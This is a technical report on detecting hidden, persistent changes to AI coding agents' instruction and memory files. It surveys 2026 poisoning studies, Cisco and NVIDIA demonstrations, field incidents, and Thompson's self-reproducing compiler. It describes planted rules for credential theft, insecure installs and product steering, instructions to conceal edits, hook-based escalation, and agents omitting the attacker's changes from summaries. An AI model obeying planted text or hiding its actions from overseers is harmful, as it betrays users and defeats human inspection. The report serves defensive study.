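# Detecting hidden changes to an AI agent's standing instructions and memory

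## What an agent loads at the start of a session, and who can change it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as writing software, answering customers and processing paperwork for companies. It reads messages and files, picks a next step, runs a command or calls an online service, and uses the result to continue. Much of an agent's behavior comes from plain text that it loads at the start of every session. People write part of this text, known as the agent's standing instructions, which include a system prompt, instruction files with names like AGENTS.md, and packaged procedures called skills. Another part is the agent's memory, which the agent itself writes in one session and reads in later ones.

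Most of an agent's standing instructions and memory is stored in ordinary files. Anyone who can edit these files can change how the agent behaves, and the change persists across restarts. They can also add an instruction not to mention the change, so asking the agent about it is a weak test. Computer security engineers have built partial solutions to an older version of this problem, which is how to check a machine whose own reports may be false. Whether those solutions work for agents depends on what an agent loads, where it loads it from, and who can write to it.

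### A model that keeps nothing between calls

A language model by itself is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that such a function has no side effects and no persistent state. The model retains nothing from earlier sessions, or even from earlier messages in the current one.

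Continuity comes from the harness, the ordinary program around the model. Before every call, the harness combines the standing instructions, the memory, the conversation so far and any tool results into one long text, the context, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a request to run a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven such systems and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The eleven harnesses range from roughly 100 lines of code to about a million. The loader is the part of the harness that finds instruction and memory files and puts them into the context.

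Li and colleagues stress that in this design, text from every source goes into the same model, whether a developer wrote it, the user typed it or a tool fetched it. They say the model has no way to distinguish one source from another, which is a bit too strong, since developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a web page. But that training creates only a tendency, and no mechanism stops a sentence in a file from working as an instruction. Li and colleagues also stress that, by default, the harness carries out the model's commands with all the rights of the person who started the agent.

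### Three session starts

Claude Code is the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. When a developer starts it in a project folder, the harness fills the context before the developer has typed anything. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives the order:

1. The system prompt, which the user never sees.
2. The opening of MEMORY.md, Claude's notes to itself from earlier sessions. The loader takes the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.
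3. Facts about the environment, such as the working directory and the operating system.
4. The names of external tools.
5. One line of description for each available skill.
6. The user's personal CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that applies to every project.
7. The project's own CLAUDE.md.

In Anthropic's illustrative session, these seven items total about 7,850 tokens, and the user's request that follows them is 45 tokens. None of these items appears in the terminal.

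According to Anthropic's documentation, the loader collects a CLAUDE.md from the working directory and every directory above it, then joins them, outermost first. Each file can import others, to a depth of four. An employer can install a machine-wide file that loads before the personal and project ones. The loader also reads general rule files from the project's rules folder. If the project has no CLAUDE.md, the loader looks for AGENTS.md, a name that other coding agents also use.

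Other text loads later in the session or not at all. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads when Claude opens a file there. The full text of a skill loads when the user invokes it or Claude selects it as relevant. The detailed notes referenced in MEMORY.md load only if Claude opens them. When a conversation outgrows the context, the harness replaces it with a summary (compaction) and rereads the project's root CLAUDE.md from disk, so an edit made in the middle of a session can take effect without a restart. The loader also strips certain comments from CLAUDE.md, so the text on disk and the text in the context differ even in normal operation.

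A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as session start or just before a tool call, regardless of what the model decides. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, plain text that a session-start hook prints goes into Claude's context. Instruction files cannot force the harness to act. They are "context, not enforced configuration", which Claude reads and usually follows.

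Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds its instructions once per run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads one file from the user's Codex folder, then at most one from each directory on the path from the project's root down to the working directory. If a directory contains both AGENTS.override.md and AGENTS.md, Codex uses the override file. It combines the files and stops adding at 32 KiB unless the user raises the limit. Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Instruction Stack*, lists four locations for skills: the repository, the user's home folder, an administrator's folder and the installation itself. Codex reads a skill in full only when the task seems to match its description or the user calls for it. Memory is off by default. When the user turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex works in the background to turn earlier conversations that have been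 idle for a while into local files, and injects those memories into later sessions.

OpenAI suggests checking what Codex has loaded by asking it to summarize its current instructions or by reading its log. An attacker who plants an instruction telling the agent to stay silent is trying to defeat the first check.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people talk to through chat services. Its *Agent runtime* document lists the files that the harness injects on the first turn of a new session: AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, IDENTITY.md for the agent's name, USER.md for the user's profile, MEMORY.md if it exists, and BOOTSTRAP.md on a first run. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the agent doesn't choose to read SOUL.md, because the text is already there when it starts. The latest two days of daily notes load after an explicit reset, and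 the agent has to search for anything older.

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says "there is no hidden state" because the model remembers only what is saved to disk. This is true of memory but not of the whole prompt, since OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes hooks that can "mutate or replace" the injected files as they load. *Bundled hooks* documents another optional hook that follows the instructions in a file called BOOT.md at every start. It does this in a temporary session, and the final answer is not sent to anyone unless the instructions name a recipient.

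### The loop from text to behavior to text

Claude Code saves notes to MEMORY.md and its companion files while it works, and the notes stay there until the user or Claude changes them. A user can also tell Claude to add a line to CLAUDE.md, so standing instructions and memory differ more in who usually writes them than in who can. In Codex, a background job writes the memory files. *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one model that extracts notes from each past session and a second agent that merges them into global files. Later sessions receive a summary of those files. Before compaction, OpenClaw runs a silent turn in which the model saves whatever seems worth keeping to the day's note. A scheduled job, which its developers call dreaming, later scores the accumulated material and adds some of it to MEMORY.md.

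A sentence from an email can stay in an agent's memory long after the agent reads it. In session one, the agent writes a note about the email, and a background job merges the note into MEMORY.md. In session two, the loader puts MEMORY.md into the context, and the agent acts on it, then writes new notes based partly on what it has just done. By session five, the email may be gone, and the sentence looks like something the agent worked out for itself. This can happen through the normal operation of memory, without an attacker.

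Codex and OpenClaw both have protections against this risk. Codex has a setting that keeps conversations which used web search or external tools out of memory generation. OpenClaw goes further and records the origin of every entry in its memory index (owner, agent, untrusted or system), in database columns that, according to OpenClaw, "the model cannot write through prose". Untrusted material cannot enter long-term memory through dreaming. OpenClaw is much less strict about direct edits to the files, on the grounds that any process able to make them "already controls the agent workspace". That is reasonable up to a point, but it means that a line an intruder typed in by hand can be promoted to long-term memory like any of the owner's notes.

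Saved conversations can also carry planted text into a session. Li and colleagues placed a forged record in the stored transcripts of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and all three loaded it as a message from the user when the session resumed. Planted text can reach an agent through ordinary product features, but it takes experiments to determine how often that text then steers the agent.

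### Persistence and self-concealment

A change is persistent if later sessions also load it. It is self-concealing if it makes the agent, or the tools people use to inspect the agent, hide it.

Persistence and concealment can occur separately. If a user tells Claude Code always to use a particular package manager, Claude saves the preference, follows it for months, and has no reason to hide it from anyone who asks. That change is persistent but not concealed, and so is a malicious line that doesn't ask the agent to keep it secret. Conversely, a web page might include an instruction to praise a product and to leave that instruction out of any summary. The agent may comply and conceal the instruction, but if it saves nothing to memory, the next session starts without it.

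A change that conceals itself in this sense interferes with the user's attempts to inspect it, whereas text that is merely kept off the screen can still be inspected. Claude Code loads thousands of tokens out of the user's sight, but the user can run a command to list the loaded files. OpenClaw's memory-saving turn runs silently, but the user can open the saved note afterwards.

### An agent that checks invoices

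Take an invented agent that checks invoices for a mid-sized company. It starts a session each morning, compares incoming invoices with purchase orders, and approves them for payment or holds them. Its harness loads four pieces of text:

- A system prompt from the company's software team, which sets out the agent's job and its tools.
- AGENTS.md from the finance department, with the rule that every invoice gets a second check against the delivery record before payment.
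- MEMORY.md, the agent's own notes: which suppliers number their invoices oddly, whom to ask about freight charges.
- One skill, a procedure for matching an invoice to its purchase order. Its description loads at the start and its full text when the agent needs it.

Someone adds a line to MEMORY.md that exempts one supplier from the second check and includes a request that the agent not mention the line.

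The agent may notice that the line contradicts AGENTS.md, but it may not recognize a note phrased as a learned exception as a contradiction. Anthropic also warns users that when two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". If the agent follows the line, that supplier's invoices go through on one check every morning, and the agent's daily report looks the same as before.

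### Four levels of compromise

How hard the line is to find depends mostly on what else the attacker controls.

| Level | What the attacker controls | Who could reach it | The supplier exemption at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-level | Stored instructions, memory or skills, and nothing else | A colleague who can edit the files; the author of a shared skill; a program running under the user's account; an outsider whose email the agent turns into a note | Sits in MEMORY.md, where anyone who opens the file can read it |
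| Loader-level | The harness, including the loader | Anyone who can install a hook or plugin, change the harness's settings or tamper with an update | MEMORY.md on disk is clean, and the harness adds the line while assembling the context |
| Host-level | The machine beneath the harness | An administrator; the company that rents out the server; an intruder with administrator rights | The operating system shows inspectors a clean MEMORY.md and gives the harness the altered one |
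| Model-level | The model, or the provider's service that runs it | Staff of the provider or an intruder there; someone who tampered with the training data or the model's weights | No file contains the line. The model itself lets the supplier's invoices through and does not say so |

An attacker can compromise the loader using functions that the products advertise. OpenClaw gives the example of a hook that swaps SOUL.md for an alternate persona, and an attacker would need the same operation to swap MEMORY.md. Anthropic says a Claude Code hook can replace a tool's output before Claude sees it. If an invoice agent with a similar harness opened MEMORY.md to check its own notes, it could receive a doctored copy and then deny the exemption in good faith.

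An attacker with access at one level may be able to reach another. One who starts with only the ability to plant text can try to get the agent to edit a settings file and install a hook, because the agent acts with the user's authority. Built-in restrictions may not stop this. Li and colleagues found that a file write refused by the agent's file tool succeeded when the agent used a shell command instead. Claude Code lets an operator use a hook to log or block changes to settings and skills during a session, but the categories Anthropic lists for that hook are four kinds of settings file plus skills, not memory files. An investigator who finds a planted line should therefore treat text-level access as the minimum the attacker achieved.

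Host-level control includes the two levels above it in the table, at least for whatever runs on that machine. Model-level control differs because the provider has no direct access to a customer's disk, although a model that runs every command with the customer's authority gives it something fairly close. For Claude Code and Codex, one company supplies both the harness and the usual model, so an intruder at that company might gain control at both levels.

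### Operator and overseer

The operator and an overseer might both want to know whether the exemption exists. The operator runs the invoice agent and has access to its machine, so they can open the files, read the logs, reinstall the harness and shut it down. The overseer, such as an outside auditor or a supplier who suspects a rival of getting easier treatment, has no such access and sees only what the operator or the agent sends. The overseer also has to consider that the operator may have added the exemption.

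Four terms from computer security come up whenever either of them tries to check.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. If the finance department keeps the hash of the approved AGENTS.md as a baseline, a different hash later shows that the file has changed, but not how. MEMORY.md is harder to check this way because the agent changes it every day for legitimate reasons.

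A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The finance manager signs AGENTS.md with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The signature doesn't show whether the text is sensible, and anyone who steals the private key can also sign.

An attacker who controls the program that computes the hash and compares it with the baseline can make that program keep reporting the old value. A second program can check the first, and a third can check the second, but the chain has to end at a component that nothing beneath it checks, called the root of trust. Computer makers often put the root of trust in a chip or in code that later software cannot rewrite, and measured boot starts from it.

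The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the result of a check to hold, including the root of trust. When the operator opens MEMORY.md in a text editor, the trusted computing base is the editor, the operating system and the hardware. It doesn't include the harness, so the operator learns what is on the disk even if an attacker controls the harness. To learn what the harness then put into the context, the operator must either trust the harness or capture the context somewhere outside it. If the operator asks the agent instead, the trusted computing base also includes the harness, the model and the entire context, including any line an attacker planted there.

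## How well planted instructions persist and steer later sessions

A planted line such as the supplier exemption can do damage only if it gets into something the agent loads, steers the agent, and survives into later sessions. Several research groups measured these steps in 2026, with results ranging from 0% to 100%. Most of their figures are conditional on an earlier step having succeeded. An experiment that starts with the text already in the file does not measure how hard it is to plant, and a success rate among stored lines excludes attempts in which the agent stored nothing.

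### Text already in the files: the *Bad Memory* experiment

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the workspace of a fictional software engineer. It held a small library of graph algorithms, notes on past technical decisions, a summary of the engineer's finances and rules for how the assistant should behave. Only the root instruction files (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) loaded automatically. The agent had to open the others itself, following instructions in the root files.

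The researchers ran Claude Code with two Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and Codex with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the stronger GPT-5.5. Their attacker has only text-level control. They wrote three malicious rules, each for the file where a user would most plausibly keep something like it:

- **Credential theft.** A rule in the automatically loaded coding instructions, dressed up as an audit requirement, made new program files reveal the user's private login key.
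- **Unauthorized tool use.** A note among the engineer's software preferences told the agent to install an outdated package with known security holes.
- **Brand targeting.** A rule in the general behavior file told the agent to recommend one particular credit card whenever finance came up.

In a probe session, the user sets an ordinary task that gives the rule a chance to take effect, such as adding a search algorithm to the library or advising on everyday spending. Some runs had only one probe. Others continued with an unrelated session, in which the agent might tidy its files, and then a second probe. The researchers ran each combination ten times. The last two columns below come from the longer runs.

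| Model | Planted rule | Followed in a single probe | Followed in first, then second probe | Still in the files at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Credential theft | 80% | 60%, 100% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Tool use | 100% | 80%, 10% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brand | 10% | 10%, 0% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | Credential theft | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Tool use | 90% | 70%, 90% | 100% |
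| Opus 4.7 | Brand | 0% | 0%, 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | Credential theft | 30% | 30%, 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool use | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Brand | 40% | 40%, 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Credential theft | 0% | 0%, 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tool use | 80% | 80%, 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Brand | 100% | 100%, 90% | 100% |

Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Haiku followed the credential rule 80% of the time in the single probe but 60% in the first probe of the longer sequence, even though the two are the same test. A result of 0% from ten trials is compatible with a true rate of over a quarter. The researchers also warn against comparing goals with each other, because each goal had its own file.

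Some of the differences are still too large to be noise. Both stronger models refused every time to expose the key, but Opus installed the insecure package in nine of ten runs and GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card in all ten. A more capable model seems to help when the rule is plainly malicious, but much less when the rule looks like a normal preference, as the supplier exemption does.

A lower rate in the second probe doesn't necessarily mean the model has recovered. Haiku and GPT-5.5 mostly skipped the installation the second time because the package was already there. On the credential rule, Haiku's rate rose from 60% to 100%. It had written the key-reading code into a program file in the first session, and in the second it treated that file as the project's usual style. By then, deleting the rule from CLAUDE.md might not have stopped the behavior. GPT-5.2 scored 0% on the tool-use rule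 even though it accepted the instruction as legitimate, told the user to do the installation, and moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, where it would load every session.

Whether a model obeyed a planted rule had little to do with whether it left the rule in place. In the longer sequence, Opus followed planted rules in only 26.7% of probes, but the rules survived in 96.7% of its runs. When Opus recognized the brand rule as an injection, it ignored the rule, warned the user and asked whether to delete the lines. The Codex models usually deleted the credential rule and wrote a safeguard in its place. Asking first is reasonable for an agent that edits someone else's files, but an invoice agent that runs unattended every morning may get no answer. The rule would then stay in the file, and a later session on a weaker model would load it.

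The researchers also combined two different rules, one per probe, in all six possible orders. Opus followed the rules least often (18.3% on average) and Haiku most often (52.5%). Both rules persisted in 93.3% of Opus's runs and 23.3% of GPT-5.2's. The order mattered for Opus, which followed the tool-use rule in 70% of runs when that rule came first and in none when the credential rule came first. Gadgil and colleagues suspect that an obviously malicious rule makes a model less likely to follow the next one, though they did not test this. If they are right, a single mild rule is harder to defend against.

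### Getting outside text in

In all of those trials, the researchers had planted the rules themselves. They had earlier tried to get the agents to write such rules into their own files by showing them malicious outside content, but this rarely worked. This is a little surprising because the workspace's behavior file told the agent to record anything useful without asking permission. The paper gives no success rate for these attempts, reporting only that they "do not trivially succeed", and suggests that the agents treat such files as more privileged. Its main contrast is that rules are hard to plant but effective once planted. It supports the effectiveness with counted trials, but the difficulty only with exploratory attempts.

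Groups that targeted memory rather than instruction files got text in far more often. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, assume an attacker who cannot touch the memory or the system prompt and can only leave text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. They identify four channels by which that text becomes memory:

1. The text asks the agent to remember something, and the agent complies.
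2. The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the agent decides that the text qualifies.
3. The harness compacts a long conversation, and the summary carries the text into memory.
4. The agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill, including a step that the attacker supplied.

They trace the channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track which source a sentence came from. Two are in the wording of prompts, which give vague criteria for what to save and ask for summaries that don't record where text came from. The other five are in the architecture, such as the lack of a check between the decision to save and the save itself. From these weaknesses they derive six classes of attack, ranging from open commands to invented facts and invented records of past success.

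The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 attack cases. It measures separately how often an agent stores the attacker's instruction and how often a stored instruction affects a later session. OpenClaw stored 34% of the instructions, and 17% of the stored ones had an effect later. For HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of roughly 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

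Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to memory design. HERMES saves more readily, compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters, and loads its saved notes into the system prompt every time it starts. They say OpenClaw has to search for its notes, but OpenClaw's documentation lists MEMORY.md among the files that load automatically, so a line that reached that file might behave more as it would in HERMES.

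For the invoice agent, the most relevant type of attack is the invented fact, a sentence that reads like ordinary business information and contains no command. OpenClaw stored these in 8% of cases and HERMES in 64.5%. These rates are probably lower than they would be in a normal deployment, because for email, Slack and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the text in a labeled block and told it to treat the block as untrusted.

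Attackers can get more false memories stored by refining their wording. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document plants a false memory about the user that lies dormant until a later conversation makes it relevant. They compared a simple planted message with wording that an automated search had refined against other models. When GPT-5.5 controlled its own memory tool, it stored 4.2% of false preferences and beliefs from the simple message and 99.8% from the refined wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% from the refined wording, but only 6.5% when the false memory concerned actions with tools. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers changed the surrounding software to present documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's product does.

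The researchers then tried some of the attacks that had worked in the laboratory by hand on live web products. The attacks planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts with ChatGPT, 24 of 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 with Kimi-K2.6. These figures are good evidence that the laboratory results carry over to real products, but they don't show how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

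The difference in how much effort went into refining the messages probably explains much of the gap between these results and those in *Bad Memory*. Unrefined messages aimed at an instruction file mostly fail, while refined messages aimed at a memory tool, which exists to save things about the user, mostly succeed. None of these studies tried refined messages against CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

### Whether stored text comes back and steers the agent

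A stored line can steer a session only if it is loaded into the context. In the main experiments of Pulipaka and colleagues, a separate model chose which memories to load. It picked the false memory for 90–98% of later requests on a related topic and for 3–18% of unrelated ones. Once the memory was in the context of a related task, the agents did what the attacker intended 60–89% of the time. From start to finish, the attack worked in 41–74% of related conversations when the goal was a false preference or belief, and in 3–66% when it was an action. Its success rate on unrelated topics never exceeded 5%. However, an attacker who plants an exemption for one supplier needs it only when that supplier sends an invoice, and the memory is relevant then.

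*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five open-source memory systems while keeping the agent's model and tasks the same. The agent, running GPT-5.6-Luna, worked through series of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, one per session. A single tool result in the first session contained the attacker's instruction. The researchers tested each memory system first with a plainly worded instruction and then with wording that a second model had refined for that system.

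| Memory system | Instruction stored, at least in part | Reached the context of later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the five systems stored the instruction almost every time. Mem0 was the exception, probably because it extracts facts from each session and discards some of the rest. Most of the variation therefore arises after storage. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session but returns only short facts about how things relate, which often omit the instruction. A-MEM searches whole session notes, and Memora can return the original episodes, so both retrieved the instruction in most later tasks. With plain wording,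 agents acted on the instruction in only about a quarter of the tasks in which it reached the context, or a seventh with Mem0. Refined wording raised that share to 64% for Letta.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a case similar to the invoice agent's. An imported note told the agent to name a different recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers then deleted the note, opened a new session and asked for a routine summary. They built 288 such cases around the different people the result could harm, and ran them on OpenClaw and Claude Code with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

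Agents retained the rule from outside content 75–92% of the time. Once they had retained it, they followed it in 59–76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. The setup encouraged retention because the first task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and an agent that saved nothing got one more prompt in the same session. These rates therefore apply more to cases where a user unwittingly approves a bad import than to cases where an agent happens to read an email.

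In 56% of the cases with a retained rule, the agent followed the attacker's rule, delivered everything the user had asked for and showed nothing odd in its execution record. An operator watching only for failed tasks or erratic runs would miss these cases. Adoption varied widely with the attacker's goal. Agents adopted a changed configuration setting in 85% of cases and a changed payment destination in 78%, but a wastefully high number of repeated attempts in only 35%. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini changed the overall rate by at most about three points, while switching from OpenClaw to Claude Code lowered it by 12 to 17. Wang and colleagues caution that the two agents also carried different saved material between sessions, so memory design alone may not explain the difference.

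### How long it lasts

The same group separately tested what happens to a planted rule while the agent does other work. They exposed Claude Code to the rule once, without the extra prompt, in 120 cases for each of two models. They then ran up to four ordinary business sessions that were unrelated to the rule and included no request to correct or delete memories. After zero, two and four of these sessions, they ran the same test task using a copy of the memory.

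| Sessions in between | GPT-5: rule retained | GPT-5: rule followed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: rule retained | Gemini 2.5 Flash: rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 32.5% | 36.7% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

Each model lost eight retained rules over the four sessions, and no rule that was missing at the start appeared later. Behavior was less regular, since for each model nine cases that followed the rule at first no longer did after four sessions, while three that hadn't followed it began to. If rules kept disappearing at this rate, which three measurements can't establish, half of those retained at first would remain after 15 to 20 sessions. That is three or four weeks for an agent that starts one session every working day.

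The *MemoryDojo* tests run longer, up to 60 sessions in a series. With four of the memory systems, the attack affected fewer tasks over time. With Letta, it affected about 15% of tasks throughout, including in sessions run more than 30 sessions after the attack. Letta keeps a block of core memory permanently in the context, and a MEMORY.md that loads every morning works in much the same way.

A planted instruction affects fewer later tasks when the agent's memory already holds many other conversations. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations before the attack, the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%, depending on the system. Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no affected tasks, apparently because the instruction was no longer saved to core memory. An agent with months of notes may therefore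 be harder to poison than a new one. But even with the earlier conversations in memory, the attack affected at least one later task in 45% of the series that used Memora.

Planted text also works less often when the agent rewrites its memory. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report that their attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, but roughly 3% to 15% of the time when it condensed that history into lessons. When the memory discarded its oldest content, ordinary planted text soon disappeared, but text that got the agent to copy it forward lasted the whole experiment.

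### Demonstrations on Claude Code and Codex

Idan Habler and Amy Chang, researchers at Cisco, demonstrated an attack that began with a malicious software package. When the user asked Claude Code to set up a project and approved the installation, code in the package overwrote Claude's memory files for every project on the machine. It also kept automatic memory switched on and changed the settings for hooks, which took the attacker from text-level to loader-level control in the same step. Afterwards the agent advised users to keep a secret access key directly in shared source code and gave no security warning.

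Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. According to Cisco, this significantly reduces the problem because memory no longer has the same authority over the model. However, MEMORY.md still loads at the start of each session, so its text still reaches the model. Anthropic also said that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including any script running under that account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

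NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a similar attack on Codex. A malicious software library wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project while Codex was working there. When the developer asked for a small change to a greeting, Codex followed the file's instructions and added a long delay to the program instead. The file also contained an instruction not to mention the delay, and the summary sent to reviewers left it out.

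NVIDIA reported this attack to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. On August 19, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair. It is fair about access, since an attacker who can already run code on the machine could alter the program directly. But the planted text can remain after a company finds and removes the library, so the company's agent may still make the attacker's changes and leave them out of its summaries.

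### Attacks in actual use

Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory. Forever Security, which sells monitoring software, reports in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that in October 2026 it caught a coding agent on a customer's machine acting on an AGENTS.md file with instructions to install a known malicious package. Someone had planted the file in the Downloads folder. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company stopped the agent before any code ran and could not determine how the file had arrived. According to the title of the company's post, attackers drop such files from the web, but the company established only that a web page could do so.

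*AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, a report by the news site VPNLab, describes a company's own tests in which Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. About half of the company's customers had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder.

The security company Snyk, cited by Gadgil and colleagues, documented a campaign on ClawHub, a site for sharing agent skills, in which malicious skills altered SOUL.md and MEMORY.md to persist. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described what they call AI recommendation poisoning, the manipulation of an assistant's memory for profit.

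Some attackers target the harness, so they don't need to persuade a model. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a 2026 worm that wrote itself into the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and several other developer tools, which then ran its code automatically. On October 29, 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the company's own channels were unaffected.

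None of these accounts links a specific loss of money or data to an agent that followed planted text in a later session. That is only weak evidence that such losses haven't happened. In the *MemHarmBench* tests, most sessions in which the agent followed a retained rule ended with completed work and a clean record, so a company whose invoice agent behaved that way would have little reason to open MEMORY.md.

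## Thompson's self-reproducing compiler and its counterpart in agents

If the supplier exemption is only a line in MEMORY.md, anyone who opens the file can read it. But reading source code does not always reveal a change to a compiler, the program that translates source code into the binary code a machine runs. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a compiler with an alteration that appears nowhere in its source code and comes back whenever someone rebuilds the compiler from that clean source. Engineers call this the trusting-trust attack. An agent that writes its own memory is somewhat like a compiler that compiles itself, but the two differ in ways that affect how someone could find the change.

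### A trap door that survives recompilation

Thompson took the idea from Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers. In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), they studied how an intruder could break into Multics, a time-sharing operating system, and keep access. An intruder who gets in through a flaw loses access when the maintenance staff fix it, so a careful intruder leaves a trap door, a hidden alteration that lets them back in. Binary code is a good place to hide one because changes there don't appear in the source listings, but recompiling the program from source removes the trap door.

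An intruder can alter the compiler so that, whenever it compiles a module of the most privileged part of Multics, it adds a trap door to the binary and leaves it out of the listing. Most of that code was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler, so the compiler could add the same alteration to new copies of itself. Karger and Schell estimated that a compiler trap door would cost perhaps five times as much as a simpler one, and added that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times the cost of a simpler one nominal.

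They also described a variant, the initialization trap door, in which the intruder alters the code that starts the system so that it inserts other trap doors at every start. They expected it to be hard to find because startup is usually complicated and few people understand it. The start of an agent's session, when the loader gathers text from half a dozen sources, gives an attacker a similar place to hide changes.

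Karger and Schell planted a trap door in the Multics development system at MIT that was simpler than the compiler version, which they did not build. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recall confirming that the manufacturer, Honeywell, then shipped it to the Pentagon. It was discovered about a year after their report, during a security audit at General Motors, because it returned an odd error.

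### How Thompson built it

Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), builds the attack from two harmless ideas. One is a self-reproducing program, which outputs an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

The other idea is that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source. The Unix C compiler was itself written in C. Suppose a programmer wants C to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The compiler's source can't use the symbol yet, because the existing compiler would reject it. So the programmer writes the number 11 in the source, compiles it, installs the result, and then replaces the number with the new symbol. The number is no longer in the source, but each compiler passes it on to the next one it compiles. Thompson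 said this was as close to a learning program as he had seen.

The attack combines the two:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that checks whether it is compiling the login program. If so, it produces a login program that also accepts a password the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds a second alteration that checks whether the compiler is compiling itself. If so, it inserts both alterations into the new copy, using the self-reproducing program.
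3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both alterations from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but anyone who recompiles either gets the altered version. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that an attacker could alter any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode, and that the alteration gets harder to find at lower levels.

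Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document he could no longer identify, and Karger and Schell later sent him a copy. Wheeler (2009) reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson successfully used the attack against another group at Bell Labs and that the altered compiler never left the company. Garcia (2023), in *trusting trust code*, quotes the programmer Russ Cox's announcement that Thompson had sent him the original code and that Cox had annotated and published it.

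Accounts differ on whether anyone discovered Thompson's attack. Wheeler writes that nobody did. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, someone in another department noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the self-copying. Wheeler's version has better support, since the notes rely on forum posts. If the story is true, an investigator found the attack by measuring the binary's size, which Thompson had forgotten to control.

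### Trigger, payload and non-discovery

According to Wheeler, the attack depends on triggers, payloads and non-discovery. A trigger is a condition under which the altered compiler acts. A payload is the code that then carries out the malicious action, such as accepting the extra password. Non-discovery means that the victims don't notice the attack. The attack needs at least two triggers, one for the program the attacker wants to corrupt and one for the compiler itself.

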